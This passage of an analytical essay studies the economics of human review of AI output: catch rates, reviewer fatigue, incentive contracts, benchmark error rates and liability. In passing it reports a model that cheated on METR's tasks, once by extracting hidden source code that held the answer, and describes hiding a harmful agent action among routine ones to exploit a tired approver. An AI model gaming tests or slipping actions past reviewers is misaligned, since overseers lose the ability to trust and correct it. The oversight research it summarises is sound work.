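The simulation compares two ways of directing reviewers. A statistical risk score can identify which cases are likely to contain an error, but not where the error is. An AI system that reads the file can flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The simulation assumes that checking one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. It also assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, and that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

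Suppose one part in ten contains an error. Without flags, reviewers would spend 200 minutes, or $133, for each error they correct. With flags, they would spend about 8 minutes, or $5. The shorter check accounts for only a factor of two in this difference, while a factor of eight comes from checking parts that probably contain errors.

In the full simulation the gap is smaller, because risk scores already direct reviewers to the cases more likely to contain errors. Review guided by risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as review that combines scores and flags, among the 25 jurisdictions where both approaches bring errors below the federal penalty threshold. But at the assumed 10 minutes per part, checking earned and unearned income would take 20 minutes, whereas staff in the case study took under 5. At their pace, the ratio could fall to about two. Combined review remained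 cheaper in most jurisdictions when the simulation used shorter checks, so the finding that it costs less seems more reliable than the sevenfold estimate.

The Swedish MASAI trial measured how AI changed radiologists' workload in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that reading workload fell by 44% in the trial's 2023 interim results. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from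 2 per woman to about 1.12, so about 12% of mammograms in the AI group still had two readers.

The saving did not lead to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's result met the trial's test for being no worse. AI replaced most of the second readers, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial therefore supports cutting review cost by nearly half where two people used to check each case, but it did not test removing the last human reader.

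### The price of attention

A firm can try to prevent approval fatigue by paying reviewers to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

1. The firm cannot see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for every final output that turns out to be correct.
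2. A reviewer who approves everything without looking earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, which is on a share 1 − e of tasks.
3. A careful reviewer also earns it on the errors they catch, a further share eq of tasks. Care therefore raises expected pay by eq times the bonus.
4. Attention is tiring, so the reviewer is careful only if this gain exceeds what the effort is worth to them. The firm must offer a bonus of at least

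**cost of attention ÷ (e × q)**

Suppose careful review takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 per task, and it catches 60% of errors. The bonus must then be $33 at an AI error rate of 5%, $83 at 2% and $333 at 0.5%. The firm pays it on nearly every task because nearly every output is already correct, so most of the money rewards the reviewer for the AI's accuracy. In the invoice example, where an error costs the firm $500, catching 60% of errors saves at most $15 per task at a 5% error rate, which is less than the $33 bonus. The firm would therefore give up on review, even though the reviewer values the effort at only $1.

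Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. The proven minimum also grows under more complicated schemes that depend only on accuracy, but much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/e if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the first minimum rises tenfold and the second by a factor of about 1.8.

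Both results also require that pay never falls below zero. At an error rate of 5%, a fine of $33 for each wrong output would motivate the same care, and the firm would only have to cover the reviewer's effort and expected fines. Few employers can fine their staff hundreds of dollars for one mistake, but dismissal and the loss of a professional licence work in a similar way. The paradox therefore probably applies more strongly to someone who labels data for a few cents per item than to a doctor or an auditor.

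According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect firms in this position to delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Only relying on AI entirely removes oversight, but it also saves the most on wages, so price competition would favour it when failures cost the firm little.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm show the reviewer a wrong AI output on a small share of tasks and pay a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. In the example above, if 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $33 bonus is enough to make careful review worthwhile for the reviewer. The expected cost of the bonus is $1 per task, however rarely the AI errs. A firm could use the same planted errors to measure the catch rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggested. The method fails if reviewers learn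 to recognise the planted errors. It also uses 5% of their time, in this example, on errors the firm made itself.

Experiments suggest that better incentives also slow people down. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they increased mental load, and participants completed fewer tasks. For an employer, this would mean more minutes per check.

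Routing eases the problem by raising the error rate among the tasks that people see. If reviewers receive only the 10% of invoices where the AI's confidence is lowest, the error rate in their queue is 15% instead of 2%, and the required bonus drops from $83 to $11. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, so sending them those cases wastes time and attention.

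### What a rational worker chooses

Often nobody designs the review at all. An employee who is responsible for a task decides whether to give it to an AI system and how hard to check the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. The worker gains from success, loses from failure, and bears the cost of doing the task, of checking, and of redoing the task after finding an error. More checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns. The net value of checking to the worker is

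**(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] × φ − C_v**

Here p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right, b and ℓ are the worker's gain from success and loss from failure, C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, φ is the share of AI errors found, and C_v is the cost of checking. C_w appears with a minus sign because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. The worker therefore has less reason to look closely when the rework would take a day than when it would take a minute.

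The firm applies a similar formula with its own stakes, which may be larger. The table varies only the AI's accuracy. The other values are the defaults that Huang and colleagues chose for illustration, for a worker of average speed (C_w = 2.5) who could find at most 67% of errors.

| AI accuracy | Share of AI errors the worker chooses to find | Share the firm would want found |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 58% | 67% |
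| 90% | 21% | 67% |
| 95% | 0% | 60% |

Checking stops being worth the effort to this worker, who is neither lazy nor overconfident, long before it stops being worth it to the firm. Workers also check less as AI improves in Lijo's model, but here the decline is a problem for the firm even if the firm bears all the damage itself, because it has a larger stake in success than the worker does.

Delegation can also change abruptly. In the model, the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small change can cause a switch from one to the other. With the default values, a worker who is too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile does the task by hand as long as that takes less than 1.4 units of effort. Above that, the worker hands everything to the AI unchecked, although the AI is less accurate. A firm that tracked only gradual trends in its review hours might not anticipate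 this switch.

### Keeping reviewers skilled

People who rarely do a task themselves may lose the ability to judge it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates how many cases people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

**minimum share = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)**

If people learn and forget at the same rate, the minimum share of cases is 91% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 98% when it fails on 2%. In the paper's radiology example, it is more than 90%. Skill upkeep on that scale would cancel most of the savings from using AI.

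The formula assumes that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. That seems too strict, since a radiologist who reads a scan unaided presumably learns something even if the software would have got it right. The paper also considers a version in which people learn from checking correct outputs. If they learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, the minimum is about 65% at both failure rates. So both the size of the minimum and whether it rises as AI improves depend on how much people learn from routine checking.

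Even a little practice at doing the work by hand is expensive when tasks are long. At GDPval's average costs, having experts do one task in ten by hand instead of only reviewing it adds about $27 per task, averaged over all tasks, which is nearly a third of the cost of review.

### Using AI to check AI

Checking also gets cheaper as AI improves, because AI systems can do part of it. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends tools that help people audit AI output, arguing that anything that speeds up inspection improves results. In the bonus formula, such tools lower the cost of attention and raise the catch rate.

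GDPval includes two small tests of automated checking. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They also told GPT-5 to inspect images of its finished files before submitting them, which costs almost nothing. This eliminated stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, but the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. The rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points.

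In the food-assistance simulation, the AI can compare a payslip with the wage a caseworker entered, but it cannot detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers who followed only the AI's flags ran out of detectable errors before the state reached its target. Of the 27 jurisdictions above the threshold, between 14 and 27 succeeded with flags alone, depending on which kinds of errors the AI could detect. This assumption affected the results of flag-only review more than any other.

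When one AI system checks another, shared training could produce the same problem. Catalini and colleagues represent this danger with a correlation penalty of unknown size. Suppose that an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, a checker flags 80% of the errors it can see, and a person corrects 80% of those flagged. If the checker can see all 50 errors, the person corrects 32. If 20 of them fall into a blind spot that both systems share, those 20 never reach the person, who corrects about 19 of the other 30. Even if the checker flagged all 30, the person would correct only 24.

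People can miss the same things that AI misses, too. Alex Moehring found that radiologists using an AI diagnostic tool counted information twice, because they didn't allow for the AI's assessment being based on much the same information as their own. He suggests that people may work better with a slightly weaker AI trained on different information.

Random sampling cannot turn a positive k negative, but it can reveal errors that the checker doesn't flag. In the example with the blind spot, checking 5% of the unflagged tasks at $10 each would cost about $0.49 per task overall. It would find fewer than one error per 1,000 tasks, so the firm would need many thousands of tasks to estimate the size of the blind spot, and even more as errors became rarer.

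### Missing figures on long tasks

None of these studies reports review cost as a share of total cost by industry, which is the input the models require. Patwardhan and colleagues publish a single average review time for all 44 occupations, and each of their tasks comes with complete instructions and ends in one piece of work. An AI agent that works for days may also send messages, change files or spend money, and stopping harmful actions requires someone to check those steps before they take effect.

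Whether firms can afford to oversee such agents could therefore depend on how review time grows with task length. In GDPval, review took 27% as long as the task. If that ratio held for a job that takes an expert 40 hours, review would take about 11 hours. If review still took 109 minutes, it would take less than 5% as long as the job. Rework would probably grow in either case, since AI systems won fewer comparisons on longer tasks. Firms that use agents could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording the hours their staff spend checking and redoing the agents' work, and the total cost of each job.

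## How often AI, people and reviewed AI get it wrong

The only benefit of review is the errors it prevents. In the identity for the net oversight penalty (k), this benefit depends on the AI error rate (e), the catch rate (q) and the false override rate (r). Researchers publish many error rates for AI systems, but they rarely report q and r separately, and the best-known results often don't make the comparison needed to estimate the benefit.

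### Three error rates

An AI system alone, a person alone, and an AI system whose work a person checks each have their own error rate. In the invoice example, the AI system alone gets 5% of tasks wrong, and review lowers this to about 3%. Review is worthwhile if preventing those errors saves more than the checking costs.

The error rate of a person working alone doesn't appear in k. If clerks without AI would misread 8% of the invoices, that is an equally good reason to use the AI system whether or not anyone checks its output. Yet most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, contains 1,955 such comparisons, and only 171 that also measure the AI system alone.

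An average error rate also hides rare, severe errors. Suppose, as in the example, that the AI system makes 500 errors in 10,000 invoices and they cost the firm $500 on average. But suppose 499 of them cost $50 each and one costs $225,050. If the firm examines 1,000 invoices to decide whether review is worthwhile, there is about a 90% chance that the sample doesn't include the expensive error. The firm would then conclude that an error costs $50 and that k is about $9, when the true value is −$0.25.

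The catch rate has the same weakness. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors might find nearly all the severe ones, because huge payments stand out, or might miss them because they look like any other invoice. Estimating k requires a catch rate that weights each error by what it costs the firm, but the studies below count all errors equally.

### AI alone on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts four successes in five. Rearranged to give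 failures, the curve is

**failure rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (T₅₀ ÷ t)^slope)**

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and the slope determines how quickly failures increase with length.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its slope is about 0.6. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has horizons of about 17.4 and 3.1 hours, so its slope is about 0.8. The formula gives these failure rates:

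| Time a person needs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 9% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 19% | 9% |
| 4 hours | 34% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 44% | 35% |

The 50% horizon greatly overstates how self-sufficient an AI system would be at work. If a firm needs an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the longest suitable task for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes. If it needs 90%, the formula gives about 18 minutes.

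Low error rates matter most for k, because review in the invoice example breaks even at an error rate of 4.9%, but they are hard to estimate. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) notes that AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's curve as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The predicted failure rate on a five-minute task then drops from 5% to about 1%, which would turn k in the invoice example from slightly negative to clearly positive. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

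At the other end of the curve, METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. According to Metavert, just five take 16 hours or more. METR therefore calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable, including Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, which has a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Even below that limit, a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 when only the tasks METR has kept private are counted.

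In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) puts its 50% horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. A firm faces the same choice about how to count cheating when it decides what reviewers should check. A reviewer who checks how the agent reached its result would record these attempts as errors, while one who checks only whether the tests pass would record them as successes.

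METR's failure rates may overstate e because they include failures that a firm would notice without paying a reviewer, such as a program that doesn't run. But they may understate it because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work.

The average error rate can also misrepresent individual tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An error rate of about 50% therefore describes only the last group. A firm that gives an agent the same kind of task every day may face an error rate near zero or near 100%, and it could find out which by checking a few results.

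### Whole paid projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analyses. The projects come from professionals on Upwork and took a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Three evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well.

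The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index was launched. Less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 on 6.3%. In GDPval comparisons, however, GPT‑5.5's work matched or beat the expert's 84.9% of the time. Its failure rate therefore ranges from about 15% to 94% depending on the kind of work and the standard, so no single value of e could describe it.

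Longer projects in the index are no harder for AI agents than shorter ones, whereas in METR's tests longer tasks are harder. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which skilled professionals do quickly. Outside fields such as coding, a firm can't estimate e from the length of a task and would have to measure it for each kind of work.

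A failure rate of 84% is also a poor guide to what review would cost or achieve, because many failures are obvious. Of the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed, about 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Anyone who opens the folder can catch most of these. Other errors take an expert to find. For a bathroom redesign, GPT‑5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for it.

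### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than AI alone by 0.54 on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

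The 0.54 figure bears most directly on k because it compares AI with a person to AI without one. In those experiments, adding the person made the results worse. Review with that effect would cost the firm money even if the reviewer worked for free. On tasks where people are better than the AI, people and AI together do better than people alone, so they must beat the AI alone by even more, and review would prevent errors. Whether it would prevent enough errors to pay for itself depends on the other quantities.

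Those experiments mostly involved AI from before chatbots. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 successor to this meta-analysis, finds that human-AI combinations fall short of the better partner by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The shortfall may be larger because AI systems have improved and are probably the better partner more often, but the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap, so the difference may also be chance. Individual results vary widely, and little of that variation is due to sampling error, so neither average can predict what review would do for a particular task.

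These averages also combine catches and false overrides in one number. A fact-checking experiment with 233 participants, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), shows how much that can hide. The AI system was right 70% of the time, and people who had its advice were right 66% of the time. Treating them as reviewers of that advice, the two figures imply

**r = (0.04 + 0.3q) ÷ 0.7**

The participants must have spoiled about 6% of the AI's correct answers if they corrected none of its errors, and 27% if they corrected half. Even the lower figure is far above the 1% in the invoice example. Most participants had little or no background in fact-checking, so professionals would presumably do better, but the experiment is evidence against setting r to zero, which many calculations do implicitly.

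Experiments with deliberately wrong AI suggestions come closer to measuring q. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. The lower figures are catch rates, because radiologists could only be right in those cases by overruling the suggestion. Experienced radiologists did better but still followed many wrong suggestions. In the invoice example, lowering q from 60% to 45% raises k from −$0.25 to $3.50, and lowering q to 20% raises k to $9.75.

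These radiologists had the knowledge to catch far more errors than they did. Testing reviewers without AI suggestions, as a firm might do when hiring, would therefore overestimate q. The same paper cites a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people also give too little weight to AI when it is right, which limits what they gain from it and can produce false overrides.

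### Workload

The identity for k treats q as a constant, but it probably changes with how many outputs a person has already checked. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent. Up to a capacity of C actions, the reviewer catches every dangerous one. After that, the chance of catching the nth is

**q = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)**, but never less than 20%.

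With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of errors at the 45th action and 20% from the 65th onwards. The same reviewer checking invoices would catch an average of about 60%, the value in the example, over a day of 90 invoices, and 38% over a day of 200. At 38%, k rises from −$0.25 to about $5.30, or to only about $3.50 if the tired reviewer's false overrides fall in the same proportion. That is plausible, because someone who approves everything without reading doesn't spoil any correct outputs. A firm that doubles its reviewers' quotas to halve the cost per check could therefore lose much of the error detection it was paying for.

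Turan applies the model to 125 possible actions of a coding agent, 83 of which a person ought to see. If all 125 go to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. If only the 64% with the highest risk scores go to the reviewer, 42% get through, including those the reviewer never sees. Reviewing everything is less safe because the extra actions are mostly harmless and use up the reviewer's attention. This result requires a risk score good enough to separate harmless actions from dangerous ones. If the extra actions were as dangerous as the rest, reviewing them would always catch more, since even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one in five dangerous actions.

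An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful action among routine ones. If 88% of routine actions need the reviewer's approval, hiding the harmful one among 50 routine actions gives it a 40% chance of being approved. If only 26% need approval, it takes about 100 routine actions before the chance rises above zero.

All of these figures follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and he says a study with human reviewers is still needed to fit it. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer and includes no recovery, so a firm cannot use it to work out how long a shift should be or whether breaks would help.

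A more basic problem is that reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error. Turan tried to label the actions by having an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one considered 45 safe. If people disagree as much, firms will get different values of e and q from the same records, depending on who labels them.

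### Rare errors

Better AI can make people less careful. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, as summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In models by Lijo and by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, people also check less as errors become rarer. The recruiters' worse overall performance suggests that people can cut back on checking more than is sensible.

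Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Even an alert reviewer could have a low catch rate if they see only the output. In the laboratory, some of the agents' results looked complete but came from a shortcut or from misaligned data, which the scientists noticed only when they examined the work more closely.

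Mitchell and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a review of research on automation. They cite evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. This research supports the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a formula for how q changes with e.

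### Lost practice

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model how a person's skill and reliance on AI change together. Skill grows when people do tasks themselves and decays when they delegate them. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. Because losing skill makes the AI look better by comparison, the model has two stable outcomes. A person either does all the work and becomes fully skilled, or delegates all of it and loses the skill.

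For someone exactly as skilled as the AI system, the tipping point is a delegated share of

**(1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + Δa)**

where a is the AI's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With the paper's default of Δ = 2, the tipping point is 33% at an AI skill of 0.5 and 11% at 0.8. Better AI therefore makes it easier to slide into full reliance, and short-term results improve while it happens.

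A firm can prevent the slide by fixing how much people delegate. Skill then settles at a single level, wherever it started. In the model, people who delegate 10% of their tasks keep 82% of full skill, and those who delegate half keep 33%. Delegation quotas therefore look attractive, but they would have to be low to keep people highly skilled.

Huang and Vishnoi explain in an appendix how to estimate these parameters from records of repeated tasks. Their worked example gives Δ ≈ 2.4 and a tipping point of about 10%, but they made up the data to illustrate the method, so these values are not estimates for real workers. The model also covers doing a task rather than checking it, so applying it to review requires assuming that people who can no longer do a task catch fewer errors in it.

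Loss of skill could damage review more than fatigue does. A tired reviewer tends to approve everything, which lowers both q and r. An unskilled but diligent reviewer may miss errors and still change correct outputs. In the invoice example with an AI error rate of 2%, if q drops to 40% while r stays at 1%, the reviewer corrects 8 errors in 1,000 tasks and introduces 9.8. At the original q of 60%, the reviewer corrected 12 errors, slightly more than the 9.8 introduced.

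### Errors that nobody records

A firm that reviews AI output usually knows how often its reviewers change something. That rate equals qe + r(1−e), so it combines all three quantities. The table uses the invoice example to show how misleading the rate can be, with numbers per 1,000 tasks.

| | e | q | r | Outputs changed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 60% | 1% | 40 | 30 |
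| The AI improves | 2% | 60% | 1% | 22 | 18 |
| The reviewers stop paying attention | 5% | 33% | 0.5% | 21 | 38 |

The firm's records look almost the same in the last two rows. A manager who sees corrections fall by nearly half could conclude that the AI has improved and that review is no longer worth its cost. But in the last row the AI has not improved, and more than twice as many errors reach customers as in the row above. The same ambiguity weakens Hendrycks's story, where overseers find less and less to correct. The checks that firms abandon might have become unnecessary or stopped working.

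Once the firm drops review, it loses even this imperfect signal and learns only of errors that customers report or that cause visible trouble. If a new version of the system or a new kind of invoice raises the error rate, the firm's records may not show it. The decision to stop checking is hard to correct because the firm no longer collects the data that could prove it wrong.

Automated checking can't simply replace those data. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on earlier models, for which it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT‑5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. It may still have caught as many as 88% of the unacceptable projects, because these were so common that even the remaining 12% outnumbered the good ones. The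 judge's pass rate had risen by about 15 percentage points and the human pass rate by about 3, so a firm that kept using such a judge after an upgrade would overestimate the improvement about fivefold.

METR's own scoring had the same problem. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

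Firms can separate e from q by planting errors in the outputs that reviewers check. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and also correct 30 genuine errors per 1,000 tasks, there are about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 genuine errors per 1,000 tasks. Alternatively, two people can check the same outputs independently. If each finds 30 errors and 18 of them are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The first method can underestimate the total if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, and the second if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

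Rare, severe errors are much more expensive to measure. To be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a firm would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no such errors. At $10 per check, that costs $300,000. If the reviewers catch only 60% of these errors, the firm needs 50,000 checks, which cost $500,000. Few firms would pay that to estimate one number, so for many tasks the rate of severe errors, which matters most for the loss, will remain a guess.

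### Missing catch rates for agents

The biggest gap in the data is on AI agents that work inside firms. The closest measurements of q come from radiologists who saw planted suggestions while classifying images, a task with one output and a known correct answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a reviewer has to catch a harmful one before it takes effect. Turan believes a study of real reviewers would produce the first measured fatigue curve for this kind of work.

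Estimates of false override rates are even scarcer, because few experiments report separately how often people change correct AI output. The false override rate, r, matters more as AI improves. At an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 60%, review in the invoice example removes more errors than it adds only if r is below about 1.2%, and measuring r that precisely would take thousands of correct outputs.

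Firms with approval gates can best supply these figures. They could plant errors in the queue, have a second person check a random sample, and record the cost of each error and whether the reviewer caught it. But they may be reluctant to publish the results, because a low catch rate would be awkward evidence in a dispute about who was responsible for an error.

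## How much of the damage from an error the firm pays for

A firm deciding whether to check its AI system's work counts only the losses it expects to bear. In the invoice example, borne loss (L) was $500 per error. Suppose instead that $500 is the total damage, and that customers or the public bear part of it. The table shows how the net oversight penalty (k) changes with the firm's share, and how large the total damage per error must be for review to break even.

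| Firm's share of the damage | L | k at e = 5% | k at e = 2% | Break-even damage at e = 5% | Break-even damage at e = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500 | −$0.25 | $8.90 | $488 | $4,545 |
| Half | $250 | $4.88 | $9.45 | $976 | $9,091 |
| A tenth | $50 | $8.98 | $9.89 | $4,878 | $45,455 |

At an error rate of 5%, review prevents slightly more damage than it costs, but a firm that bears only half the damage would still save money by dropping it. At 2%, reviewing for $500 errors isn't worthwhile even for a firm that bears all the damage, so the firm's share makes no difference. The share matters again for $5,000 errors, because a firm would check for them if it bore all the damage but not if it bore half. The damage a firm doesn't bear is the unpriced risk in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

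### What makes a firm pay

Several costs make up the borne loss:

**L = own losses + chance of being held responsible × (compensation + fines + legal costs − insurance payout) + profit lost from departing customers and halted work**

The chance of being held responsible has the same effect as the detection probability in the race model by Han and colleagues. A $500 claim that succeeds one time in ten adds only $50 to L.

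Courts hold firms liable for some AI errors and not others. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. But *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that US law often classes software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. Makers of automated vehicles also escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

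Customers can punish a firm by leaving, without going to court. When the support chatbot of Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, many developers cancelled, and the company apologised and paid refunds. This works only if the people harmed are customers who can leave. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it and cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Wolf River is seeking more than $110 million. Unless the claim succeeds, Wolf River bears the loss.

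### Whether the developer or the operator should be liable

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe course worth nothing and a risky one worth V. With probability z, the risky course causes harm H to someone else and the expert loses R in reputation. An AI system advises the expert which course to take, but when it hallucinates, its advice is random and right half the time. The expert can pay c to check favourable advice, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The expert, who operates the system, is liable for a share γ of the harm, and the developer is liable for the rest.

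Without advice, the expert would expect to lose X = z(γH + R) by taking the risky course. If X is less than V, the expert would take that course even after learning that the advice was worthless, so there is no point in checking. If X is greater than V, there is some level of AI accuracy at which the expert checks, provided that

**c/m ≤ V(1 − V/X)**

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, H = 20, R = 4, z = 30%, m = 80% and c = 0.2. The table applies their formulas to four levels of operator liability.

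| Operator's share of the harm | X | The expert checks when the AI's advice is wrong in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 | 5% to 43% of cases |
| 75% | 5.7 | 10% to 45% of cases |
| 50% | 4.2 | Never checks |
| 10% | 1.8 | Never checks |

Checking disappears when the operator bears less than about 51% of the harm. An expert who bears half the harm follows favourable advice without checking it if the AI is wrong in less than about 48% of cases. Even an expert who bears all the harm stops checking once the AI is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. In the model, this is the right decision because the expert has taken the whole harm into account.

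Under operator liability, though, developers have no reason to invest in accuracy, because they pay no damages and users can't see how much they invest. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better only when it leads operators to check the AI's output, and that developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough. As AI improved, lawmakers who followed this advice would make operators bear less of the loss, when falling error rates were already making review less worthwhile.

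The paper also considers a rule that makes the operator liable unless the operator checked. Operators check more under this rule than under full operator liability, but some of those checks are made only to pass the liability on. A court can more easily establish that a check took place than how careful it was, so the rule might preserve formal review while the catch rate falls.

If the developer's accuracy were public, operator liability would lead to efficient checking and efficient investment. Published error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability. But the model has only one expert, so it can't show whether an expert who checks would lose customers to one who doesn't.

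### Sanctions for unchecked legal work

Some of the clearest prices for unreviewed AI output come from sanctions for court filings that cite invented cases. In December 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals set sanctions of $500 per false citation and $1,000 per invented quotation or misstated point of law. At those rates, a brief in another case, with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, would have cost the lawyer at least $16,500. The court capped the sanction at $10,000, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*, so errors beyond that amount added nothing to it.

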